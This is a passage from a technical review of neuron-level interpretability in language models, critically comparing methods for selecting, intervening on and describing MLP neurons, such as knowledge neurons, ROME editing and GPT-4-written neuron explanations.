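Here $h_i$ is the neuron's activation, and $\alpha_i$ falls from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons selected by Probeless produced the intended change in 37% of predictions, while setting the same neurons to zero never did.

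The table shows the share of predictions with the intended change in layer 12. The number in brackets is how many neurons it took before the effect levelled off.

| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless is better at selecting neurons the model uses, even though it usually did worse than the other two rankings when tested with probes. But their test favours Probeless. The size of each neuron's shift depends on the difference between two averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference, so its top neurons receive the largest shifts. The Linear ranking usually overlapped more with Probeless than the Gaussian ranking did, so it may have had some of the same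 advantage. A fairer comparison would use the same total shift for all three rankings.

The broader warning still holds, because training a probe does not test whether later layers use the information. Hallucination neurons may be an example, since they predict errors well, but changing them had little effect on accuracy in the re-tests.

### Small circuits agree better than large ones

Antverg and Belinkov also compared the rankings directly. Two random lists of 100 out of 768 neurons would share about 13 on average, and three random lists would have fewer than two in common. In every combination they tested, the three rankings had more neurons in common than expected by chance, so the rankings partly agree.

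*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) draws on voting theory to score each method by how compatible its neurons are with those that other methods find. This is useful when nobody knows which neurons are correct, but methods can agree because they share a bias. Linear and Probeless, for example, both look for neurons that separate the classes.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* makes a more detailed comparison, using subject–verb agreement in Pythia 1B. The study ranked neurons with a *direct* version of RelP, which excludes influence that passes through other MLP blocks, then checked the results against a *total* version, which includes it. Suppose neuron A's only effect is to activate neuron B in a later layer, and B raises the logit of the right verb by 1. The direct version gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1, while the total version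 gives both a score of 1. Either score for A is reasonable, depending on whether its effect through B should count.

The study also compared two baselines for the activation and, as a further check, integrated gradients:

| Comparison | Shared in the top 50 | Shared in the top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and total RelP | 42 | 356 |
| RelP with a zero baseline and with a counterfactual baseline | 50 | 944 |
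| RelP and integrated gradients | 44 | Not reported |

The Jaccard overlap between the neurons selected by direct and total RelP falls from 0.72 in the top 50 to 0.21 in the top 1,024. Two random lists of 1,024 would share fewer than ten neurons, so the longer lists still overlap far more than they would by chance. But apart from the 42 neurons that both methods rank in their top 50, the longer lists share only about a third of their members.

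The choice between these methods makes little difference for a small circuit. All 18 neurons in the researchers' final circuit rank in the top 35 with both versions of RelP and with integrated gradients. The agreement with RelP is partly circular, because the researchers used RelP to find most of the candidates, but the agreement with integrated gradients is more independent. In a large circuit, whether many of the lower-ranked neurons are included depends on the method, so it would be risky to interpret one of them individually or to conclude much from its absence.

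The longer lists nevertheless work almost equally well. When the researchers replaced the activations of the direct list and the relevant attention heads with their averages, 98% of the preference for the right verb disappeared, a measure called necessity. The total list, tested with the heads in the same way, had a necessity of 95%. Both lists contain most of the same top neurons, and the top 16 alone provide more than half of what the neurons add to the heads. A test of the whole list is therefore weak evidence about the neurons near the bottom.

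This pattern may not hold for behaviours that are spread over more neurons. Early in Pythia 1B's training, the top 16 neurons provided less than a fifth of the gain, and the circuit needed about 555 neurons at the subject to reach half of the full effect, compared with 31 by the end of training. No small core is known to account for most of the effect of the 20,000 safety neurons in Llama 2, so different methods might disagree more about them. Direct and total RelP are also similar methods, and attribution and a sparse probe would probably agree less.

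Different lists can also reflect a real change in the model. One of the smaller Pythia models could still choose the right verb after a disruption late in training, but none of its 12 most important neurons from before the disruption were among the 30 most important afterwards.

### Neurons that hinder and answers that are lucky

Most selection methods look for neurons that support a behaviour. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, also looked for neurons that work against the behaviour. They tested two Llama 2 models and Baichuan 2 7B on four tasks: commonsense reasoning, recognising types of names, identifying phrases and classifying sentiment. Every question had four possible answers, A to D.

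Such questions have the disadvantage that a model can be right by chance. It may also prefer a particular letter. The researchers therefore asked each question in three versions with the options in a different order, and added up each neuron's attribution scores over the three. Take two invented neurons:

| Neuron | Correct answer is B | Correct answer is D | Correct answer is A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
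| Promotes the letter B | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Promotes the right answer | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

With only the first version, the letter neuron would rank higher. The researchers also counted a question as understood only if the model answered at least two versions correctly. This reduces the effect of luck, since a model that guesses independently each time would pass on about 16% of questions, compared with 25% for a single version.

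They calculated the scores with integrated gradients, using the probability of the correct letter relative to the other three, so a neuron that raises the probability of all four letters equally gets no credit. They used five questions per task and selected the 100 neurons with the highest total scores as "good" and the 100 with the lowest as "bad". They excluded neurons that seemed good on one question and bad on another.

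Switching off only bad neurons in Llama 2 7B raised its accuracy from 60% to about 66% on names, from 56% to about 70% on sentiment and from 56% to about 61% on commonsense questions, but didn't help with phrases. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect, so the gains support the claim that some neurons hinder a task. The syntactic circuit in Pythia 1B also includes neurons that seem to oppose the right verb form.

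A bad neuron can still help the model overall. Entropy neurons, for example, can lower the probability of a right answer and still reduce the model's average loss. Li and colleagues found that improving one task through its good and bad neurons could make another worse, so the labels apply only to a particular task.

They report that changing good and bad neurons together worked better than changing either group alone. This result is partly due to how they made the comparison. They tried eleven mixtures, from all good to all bad, and reported the best one, so the combination was very unlikely to do worse than either group alone. They also compared their method with others by how much each changed accuracy, which doesn't show how many neurons the methods have in common.

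It is also unclear how task-specific the selected neurons are. In Baichuan 2 7B, changing neurons that appeared in the lists for several tasks reduced accuracy by an average of 53% of its original value, almost the same as the 54% for neurons selected separately for each task. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign of shared abilities. One such ability could be choosing among four letters, since every task used that format. Repeating the test with free-form answers would help show whether the result depends on the format.

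### When another set will do

If two neurons carry the same signal, a hallucination detector can use either one, so a set of neurons can be useful without being unique. This would explain how a probe in the study by Cavus and colleagues could transfer between datasets whose lists of selected neurons had none in common. For detection, whether the probe works on new data matters more than whether its set of neurons is unique.

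Uniqueness matters more when a developer wants to change or protect the behaviour, because they then need to know about the whole group of neurons that contribute to it. Suppose neurons A and B each add 1 to the logit of a false answer, and the probe selects only A. Switching A off removes half of their combined effect, so the model may still give the false answer. Freezing A during fine-tuning leaves B free to change.

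Correlated neurons also complicate comparisons between lists. If a search on legal questions selects neuron A and a search on financial questions selects a correlated neuron B, the lists have no overlap, but both could reflect the same mechanism. Low overlap is evidence of different mechanisms only if repeated searches on the *same* data agree much better. When they don't, it is better to compare groups of correlated neurons, so that A and B count as a match.

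## What changing a neuron's activity proves

Researchers change a neuron's activity to find out what it contributes, because selecting the neuron doesn't show this. They often disagree about what the result proves. One of the oldest disputes is about *knowledge neurons*, small groups of neurons that supposedly store individual facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, a study of BERT.

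### Neurons for single facts

Dai and colleagues gave BERT prompts with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", in about nine wordings per fact. For each wording, they used integrated gradients to score every MLP neuron's contribution to the probability of the correct answer. They kept neurons with at least a fifth of the highest score, then discarded those that didn't recur across most of the wordings. They reasoned that this would remove neurons that respond to grammar or vocabulary, which vary with the wording, and keep neurons for the fact. About four neurons per fact remained, mostly in the top layers. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 neurons on average, and facts of different types shared almost none.

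Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. When the researchers instead chose neurons for their high activation, both changes were under 2%. These percentages are relative, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43, and the correct answer might still rank first.

The suppression result is partly built into the selection. If $\bar a_i$ is neuron $i$'s actual activation and $P$ is the probability of the correct answer, the score is

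$$\bar a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha = P(\bar a_i) - P(0)$$

The right-hand side is the probability lost when that neuron alone is set to zero. The method therefore picks neurons whose removal lowers the answer's probability, and the suppression test largely confirms that it picked such neurons. The test on web text is more independent. With the answer masked, the neurons had an average activation of 0.49 on sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, compared with 0.02 on sentences that mentioned only the subject.

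Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts. They subtracted the old answer's embedding from the neurons' value vectors and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer then ranked first in 34% of cases, but it never ranked first when they edited random neurons instead.

### Facts or word patterns

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar. In BERT, the search repeatedly selected one neuron for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron also made other plural words less likely, such as "both" and "several", but it did the same to "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but tends to come before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words occur together, not a rule of grammar. Zeroing the selected neurons overturned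 at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect word.

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues (2022) that rewrites a fact by changing the down-projection matrix of one MLP block. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

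Finding neurons for grammar is weak evidence against neurons for facts, since a model needs both. The Ottawa test is strict, because a model could store the two directions of a fact separately. The toothache example is stronger evidence, because an edit to what the model knows about dentists should carry over to a synonym. However, ROME changes a whole matrix, so its failures are stronger evidence against that kind of edit than against the neurons that Dai and colleagues found.

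Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, questioned whether a fact has its own neurons. They selected neurons separately for each wording of a fact and measured how many recurred. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts lacked a stable set under each of three selection methods. This figure depends on the researchers' choice of threshold, but even for facts above the threshold, fewer than a fifth of the neurons recurred across wordings.

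They then tried to erase the unstable facts by setting the neurons' weights to zero. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, where a score of 1 is best:

| Neurons erased | Success on the original wording | Success on other wordings | Unrelated facts preserved | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those for all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

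Chen, Cao and colleagues conclude that such neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact. The original method would not have shown this because it discards neurons that don't recur across wordings.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

ROME edits layers chosen by *causal tracing*. In a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", this method adds random noise to the subject, "The Space Needle", until the model no longer predicts "Seattle". It then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns. If restoring those layers brings back the answer, they carry information about the fact.

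In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing a fact helps with editing it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

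ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points, so the conclusion doesn't depend on ROME's high success at almost every layer.

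Their proposed explanation is that many layers could store a fact and some happen to. An edit to a different layer can override the stored fact because every layer adds to the same residual stream. If the same is true of neurons, a successful edit supports the claim that the edited neurons can control the output, but it doesn't show that they stored the fact before the edit.

### Newer evidence for and against

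*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that facts can be spread over so many neurons that the identified ones have little effect, and that SAE features are a better unit. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) raises a different objection, based on the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small. Balogh used Dai and colleagues' method to score neurons on 20 prompts and took the top 20 neurons for each. Eight neurons appeared in at least 16 of the 20 lists, although the prompts asked for different facts. Zeroing the top neurons raised the correct answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh concludes that these neurons adjust signals arriving from attention and don't store facts.

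That rise is puzzling because setting a single high-scoring neuron to zero should lower the probability. Interactions among the 20 neurons could explain it, as could a difference in how Balogh ranked them. The experiment covers one block of a small, old model, and Balogh leaves open whether the result applies to BERT.

The best recent evidence in favour of single neurons comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for neurons that represent an entity, such as a person or place, rather than a single fact. They gave Qwen2.5-7B phrases about each entity, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and picked the neuron most strongly and consistently active at the end of the name. This neuron was in the first six layers for 198 of 200 well-known entities.

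Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced a measure of recall about him from 1 to 0.12, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. Yona and colleagues then replaced the names in questions with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They gave X average activations for entities and activated one entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, its five most likely next tokens included a correct answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when another entity's neuron was activated.

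This partly answers the objection about wording, since one neuron can give access to several facts about an entity. Most misspellings of Obama's name also led to the same neuron, as did the name of Paris in several languages. But the published list contains suspicious overlaps. Troy shares a neuron with Helen of Troy, and Madrid shares one with the football club Atlético de Madrid. Because the researchers measured activations at the end of the name, these neurons may respond to the name's last word. That can't explain every case, since Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons.

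The interventions were also strong. A multiplier of −3 reverses the neuron's usual contribution and triples its size. To activate a neuron, the researchers chose the best of nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the difference between the neuron's usual value and the average. The comparison with other entities' neurons is good evidence of specific control, but neither test shows how much the neuron contributes at ordinary values. Causal effects were weaker in the other model families tested.

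### Necessary and sufficient

A neuron is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and *sufficient* if activating it produces the behaviour. Both depend on what the rest of the model is doing. Suppose neurons A and B each have an activation of 1 when a prompt mentions Dallas and 0 otherwise. A later block turns their activations $a$ and $b$ into a signal for Texas. In a *redundant* network, the signal is

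$$\text{ReLU}(a+b) - \text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

which is 1 if at least one neuron is active. In a *joint* network, it is $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, which needs both.

| A | B | Signal, redundant network | Signal, joint network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the redundant network, zeroing either A or B alone on a Dallas prompt changes nothing, but zeroing both removes the signal. A researcher who tested only one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. On a Denver prompt, setting A to 1 creates the signal. A is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and the network still uses it, because the signal depends entirely on A once B is off. In the joint network, each neuron is necessary but not sufficient.

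Dai and colleagues' score would also be 0 for both redundant neurons, because each neuron's score equals the effect of removing that neuron alone. Testing all pairs would solve this particular problem, but Llama 3.1 8B has more than 450,000 neurons, which form around 100 billion pairs.

Real models seem to contain such redundancy. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes separate sets of neurons that carry the same fact. Suppressing two such sets together greatly reduced the answer's probability, but the model could still express the fact when one set was active.

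The possible conclusions therefore depend on the intervention:

| Intervention | If the output changes | If it doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating one neuron | The output depends on it while the rest of the model runs normally | Another neuron may carry the same signal |
| Ablating a group | The output depends on at least part of the group | Neurons outside the group may be enough |
| Inserting a value from another run | That value is enough to change the output in this setting | Other neurons may need to change too |
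| Scaling beyond the usual range | The neuron can influence the output | Later layers may ignore it, or the signal may already be at its maximum |

These conclusions also assume that the replacement value doesn't cause the change by itself. They support a localisation claim only if the neurons tested are compared with similar ones.

### Values that never occur

Setting a neuron to zero may change a model's output even if the model makes no use of the differences between the neuron's usual values. For example, suppose neuron P's activation is always between 4 and 6 on real inputs, and a later neuron's activation is ReLU(3 − P). The later neuron is inactive on all real inputs. Setting P to zero raises the later neuron's activation to 3, which adds something to the residual stream that is never normally there.

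Using P's average of 5 avoids this, but averages can be unrealistic too. Suppose another neuron, Q, is at 0 on half of all inputs and at 10 on the rest:

| Replacement | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, never occurs | 0, normal |
| Mean | 5, normal | 5, never occurs |
| Value from a random input | 4 to 6, normal | 0 or 10, normal |

*Resampling* replaces a neuron's value with its value on a random input, which keeps each neuron within its normal range. The result varies from draw to draw, so researchers have to average over many draws. Half of the draws leave Q where it already was, which halves the average effect. When researchers resample several neurons at once, they should take all the values from the same input, because values from different inputs may form a combination that never otherwise occurs.

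The choice of intervention matters more in some studies than in others. Antverg and Belinkov found that shifting BERT's neurons towards another class's typical values worked far better than zeroing them. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion about editing whether they located facts by restoring activations or zeroing them. A useful check is to measure how far the intervention moves the model from its normal state, for example by how much it changes the length of the residual stream.

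Strong scaling has the same problem as zeroing P. A neuron at twenty times its normal value can dominate the residual stream, and normalisation then shrinks everything else in it. Later layers receive an input unlike any in training, so a changed answer may be weak evidence of the neuron's normal role.

### The cases side by side

The table gives one main intervention for each behaviour, with the control's effect in brackets where there is a comparable figure.

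| Behaviour | Intervention | Control | Effect | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | About 4 neurons set to zero | Very active neurons | Correct answer's probability −29% (−1.5%) | In a separate test, erasing one type of fact raised perplexity on others by 1 to 10% |
| Arithmetic | Neurons for one heuristic set to zero | Problems the heuristic doesn't cover | Accuracy −29 points (usually a smaller drop) | None known |
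| Two-step questions | One neuron scaled by 0 to 2 | None known | State instead of capital on most of 50 questions | None known |
| Long chains of reasoning | Neurons pushed towards their values in correct chains | Random neurons | Accuracy +8 points in Qwen3-4B (lower accuracy) | Programming also improved |
| Confidence | 12 entropy neurons held at their averages in Phi-1.5 | 100 random sets | Switch from remembered to copied answer on 0.4% of prompts (0.2%) | None known |
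| Hallucination | Selected neurons set to zero in Gemma 3 4B | Random neurons from the same layers | TriviaQA accuracy −2.4 points (−1.4) | Not measured |
| Safety training | 20,000 activations copied from the safety-trained model | Random neurons from the same layers | 84% of the safety gap closed in instruction-tuned models (no visible effect) | Perplexity unchanged in Llama 2 |
| Safety for text and images | On average, 88 text neurons held at their harmless averages | 300 other neurons, tested singly | Refusals of harmful images −20 points | General knowledge changed by at most 0.3 points |

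The effect sizes can't be ranked, because a relative fall in probability, a change in accuracy and a share of a gap are different quantities. The number of neurons changed also ranges from one to 20,000. Comparing each effect with its control is more informative, but only if the control is fair. The hallucination result is the weakest, with an effect less than twice that of changing random neurons. The safety training result shows one of the clearest differences from its control, but that control copied values that had hardly changed.

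Almost any damage to a model can lower its accuracy, so a drop is weak evidence unless other abilities stay intact. An improvement is harder to explain as damage, which strengthens the result for long chains. A specific error, such as answering "Texas" instead of "Austin", is also harder to explain as damage. But an improvement can mislead if the inserted values already contain the answer, as they may have in Naganna and colleagues' transfers between formats.

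### Why amplification can look stronger than suppression

Suppose a neuron adds 0.5 to the logit for refusing on each of two requests, one harmful and one harmless. Refusal leads by 2 on the harmful request and trails by 4 on the harmless one. Zeroing the neuron on the harmful request reduces the lead to 1.5, so the model still refuses. Multiplying its activation by ten on the harmless request adds another 4.5, so the model now refuses that too. Both results are consistent with a neuron that normally contributes very little, because zeroing removes only that contribution, while amplification can add any amount.

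Other neurons can also mask the effect of suppressing a neuron, either by carrying the same signal or by compensating for the loss (self-repair). Amplifying a neuron may do nothing if the signal is already at its maximum. For example, doubling A in the redundant network leaves the output unchanged.

Many studies exaggerate the difference between amplifying and suppressing neurons by using steps of different sizes. Zeroing a neuron and doubling it change its activation by the same amount in opposite directions, and Dai and colleagues found effects of similar size, 29% and 31%. Gao and colleagues scaled hallucination neurons from 0 to 3, so the largest increase was twice the largest decrease. Moving each neuron by equal steps in both directions, within the range it takes on real text, would show whether the behaviour is more sensitive to amplification than to suppression. If an effect appears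 only far outside that range, the neuron could be useful for steering the model even though it normally plays almost no part in the behaviour.

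## Whether a neuron can be described in words

An intervention can show that a neuron affects an answer without showing what the neuron responds to. Most descriptions of neurons come from reading text that activates them. How far to trust a description depends on which text the researcher read and which tests the description has passed.

### The strongest examples

Researchers usually describe a neuron by running the model on a large collection of text, recording the neuron's activation at every token, and looking for what the passages with the highest activations have in common. This is quick, but the passages come only from the top of the neuron's range and from one collection.

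The experiment on BERT that Sharkey and colleagues cite shows how misleading this can be. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked up the strongest examples for the same neuron, number 221 in the last layer, in several collections:

| Collection | Strongest examples | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | Questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash | Song titles |
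| Wikipedia passages | "On 15 September 1940, known as the Battle of Britain Day" | Historical events, or sentences that start with a date |
| Online novels | Characters pull out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie | Taking out an object |

Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But they also both found one in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, so a clear pattern is no evidence that the neuron is a natural unit. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of sentences.

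Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar vectors, with each collection of sentences occupying its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction within one collection therefore tend to be close together and share a topic, even if the direction doesn't track that topic elsewhere. Merging the collections wouldn't necessarily reveal all the patterns. In most comparisons between two collections, the ten highest activations in one were all above those in the other, so the merged list would leave out the pattern from the collection with lower activations.

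These "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's output, which has no privileged basis, so MLP neurons may be less prone to the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next token should be more consistent, and draws its examples from at least two kinds of text. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest activations in only one kind of text.

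### Explanations written and scored by a model

Reading examples by hand is too slow for a whole model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL:

1. GPT-4 reads passages with the neuron's activation listed next to each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 then sees only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
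3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is the explanation's score.

If $a_t$ is the real activation at token $t$, $s_t$ is the predicted one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are their averages, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\,\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

Suppose a neuron responds strongly to cities and more weakly to months. On a sentence of six tokens, two explanations might score as follows:

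| | We | flew | to | Paris | in | May | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | |
| Predicted from "cities" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Predicted from "cities and months" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.93 |

The first explanation misses one of the two words that activate the neuron, but its score is only slightly lower. Correlation depends heavily on the largest activations, so an incomplete explanation can score well if it predicts those. Correlation also ignores scale, so dividing every prediction by 10 would give the same scores.

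Bills and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-4's explanations were still worse than people's. Scores improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised the explanation using the neuron's activations on them. Only about 1,700 explanations, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8.

### Testing the best explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of those 1,700 explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation, then put these into sentences to see whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fitted the explanation.

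On average, neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fitted their explanations (the study's precision), and their explanations fitted 50% of the text that activated them (its recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons. For example, the neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and was active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

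The explanations therefore contain real information but are unreliable, even though they come from the top 0.6%. One reason is that Bills and colleagues calculated each score on only ten passages, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". If "2001" occurs in one passage in a thousand, there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages contains it, so the wrong explanation would almost always get a perfect score.

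The test counts any activation above zero, however weak, so an explanation that correctly describes only the strong activations would have low recall. That explanation could still be useful, as long as nobody takes it to describe everything the neuron does.

The second test checked whether the neurons have the causal role their explanations suggest. If some neurons represent the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the model's answer from 2024 to 2001. Huang and colleagues used similar tasks involving numbers, verb tenses, times and places, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. They pooled neurons with similar explanations, because a single neuron might be too weak to change the answer. The concepts they chose cover about 80,000 explanations, or 27% of the total.

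Huang and colleagues ranked the neurons by explanation score and patched between 1% and 100% of them. On most tasks, the highest-ranked neurons changed the answer about as often as random ones did. Neurons for numerical expressions did better than random ones, but still far worse than neurons chosen with a simple activation contrast between relevant and irrelevant tokens. In the first layer, the top 20% by that contrast accounted for 80% of the causal effect. They found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

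This is strong evidence against using these explanations to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence against them as descriptions of activity. Bills and colleagues explained when a neuron is active, not what later layers do with its output, and a correctly described neuron can fail the second test because other neurons carry the same signal. Single neurons may also not fail this way with newer models and explanations. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues changed the answers to most of their questions about capitals by scaling one neuron, and the neuron's automatically generated description matched the effect.

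### Vague words and exact patterns

Some explanations are too vague to test. More than 30% of those from Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings. It isn't clear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal language, such as a programming language, instead.

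*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron with a graph of tokens. The method takes the texts that activate the neuron most strongly and shortens each to the context needed for at least half of the original activation. It then replaces each important token with likely alternatives and keeps those that still activate the neuron. The graph can record, for instance, that a neuron responds to one word only after certain others. It makes exact predictions and is easy to search, but it can't express a general concept such as "cities" except by listing them, and it depends on the examples it was built from.

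Nikankin and colleagues matched arithmetic neurons to exact, general rules, but few concepts in ordinary text have rules this precise.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single description is bound to be vague or incomplete if a neuron responds to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each neuron a set of descriptions. GPT-4o writes broad explanations from the neuron's strongest examples and splits them into separate conditions. A clustering program groups similar conditions, and GPT-4o then revises one description per group for up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o writes eight candidates, and *NeuronScope* keeps the one whose predicted activations correlate best with the real ones.

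They applied this to 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers in three models. The table gives the range of averages across layers:

| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

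Liu, Miao and colleagues conclude that their method does better than single descriptions, but they don't measure the benefit of splitting each neuron into groups. The gain of about 0.05 to 0.10 comes from revision, because the version without revision used the same groups. They compare their method with ordinary single descriptions only by printing both kinds of text side by side for a few neurons, without scores. The gain from revision may be somewhat too high if the final scores come from the same text that the program used to choose among candidates.

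The number of descriptions isn't a reliable count of a neuron's meanings either, because the method can split one meaning into several and lose another. One neuron in layer 5 of Llama has three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. Rolla is a town in Missouri, so these are narrower and broader versions of one idea. Another neuron has six descriptions, all about programming, and two of them concern the start of a comment. An early draft described this neuron as responding to words such as "Calculate", but none of the final six descriptions includes this.

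### Measuring how well units separate concepts

Polysemanticity can also be measured without any descriptions, by comparing a unit's activations on text with different labels. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, did this for SAE features and for coordinates of the model's own state, using labels such as a news article's topic. For $k$ labels, let $f_i$ be the distribution of a unit's activation on text with label $i$, $M$ the average of these distributions, and $H$ the entropy in bits. The unit's separability is

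$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

$D$ is 0 if the activations have the same distribution for every label and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose a unit is either on or off, and there are two labels. If the unit is on for 90% of sports articles and 10% of business articles, $M$ is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit, each $f_i$ has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and $D$ is 0.73. At 60% and 40%, $D$ is only 0.17.

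These are the averages for Gemma 2 2B:

| Labels | Model's coordinates | SAE with 16,000 features | SAE with 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| DBpedia categories | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Types of names | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

SAE features separated the labels better in every case, though far from perfectly. In a second measure, all four parts of speech shared about 38% of the model's most active coordinates, compared with about 18% of the features in the smaller SAE.

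Part of the difference in separability may come from a scoring rule that automatically gives a 1 to any unit active for only one label. This can happen for SAE features but not for the model's coordinates, which are active on all text. The coordinates also come from the residual stream at the end of the last layer, not from inside an MLP block, so the comparison provides little evidence about MLP neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of neurons with transcoder features is more relevant.

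High separability also doesn't mean that a unit has one meaning. A unit that responds to both football and knitting patterns would separate news topics well, because the test contains no knitting patterns. The measure is more useful for predicting how precisely a researcher can remove a concept. Fereidouni and colleagues reduced each activation according to how likely it was to come from the unwanted concept. With only sports and business labels, for example, an activation that is three times as likely in sports articles has a 0.75 probability of coming from sports, so removing sports multiplies it by 0.25. In 38 of 40 comparisons, this method removed the chosen concept more selectively with SAE features than with the model's coordinates. When they set the relevant units to zero instead, SAE features did better in only 19 of 40, so most of the advantage depends on using the size of the activation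 and not just whether the unit is active.

### Training models to be easier to describe

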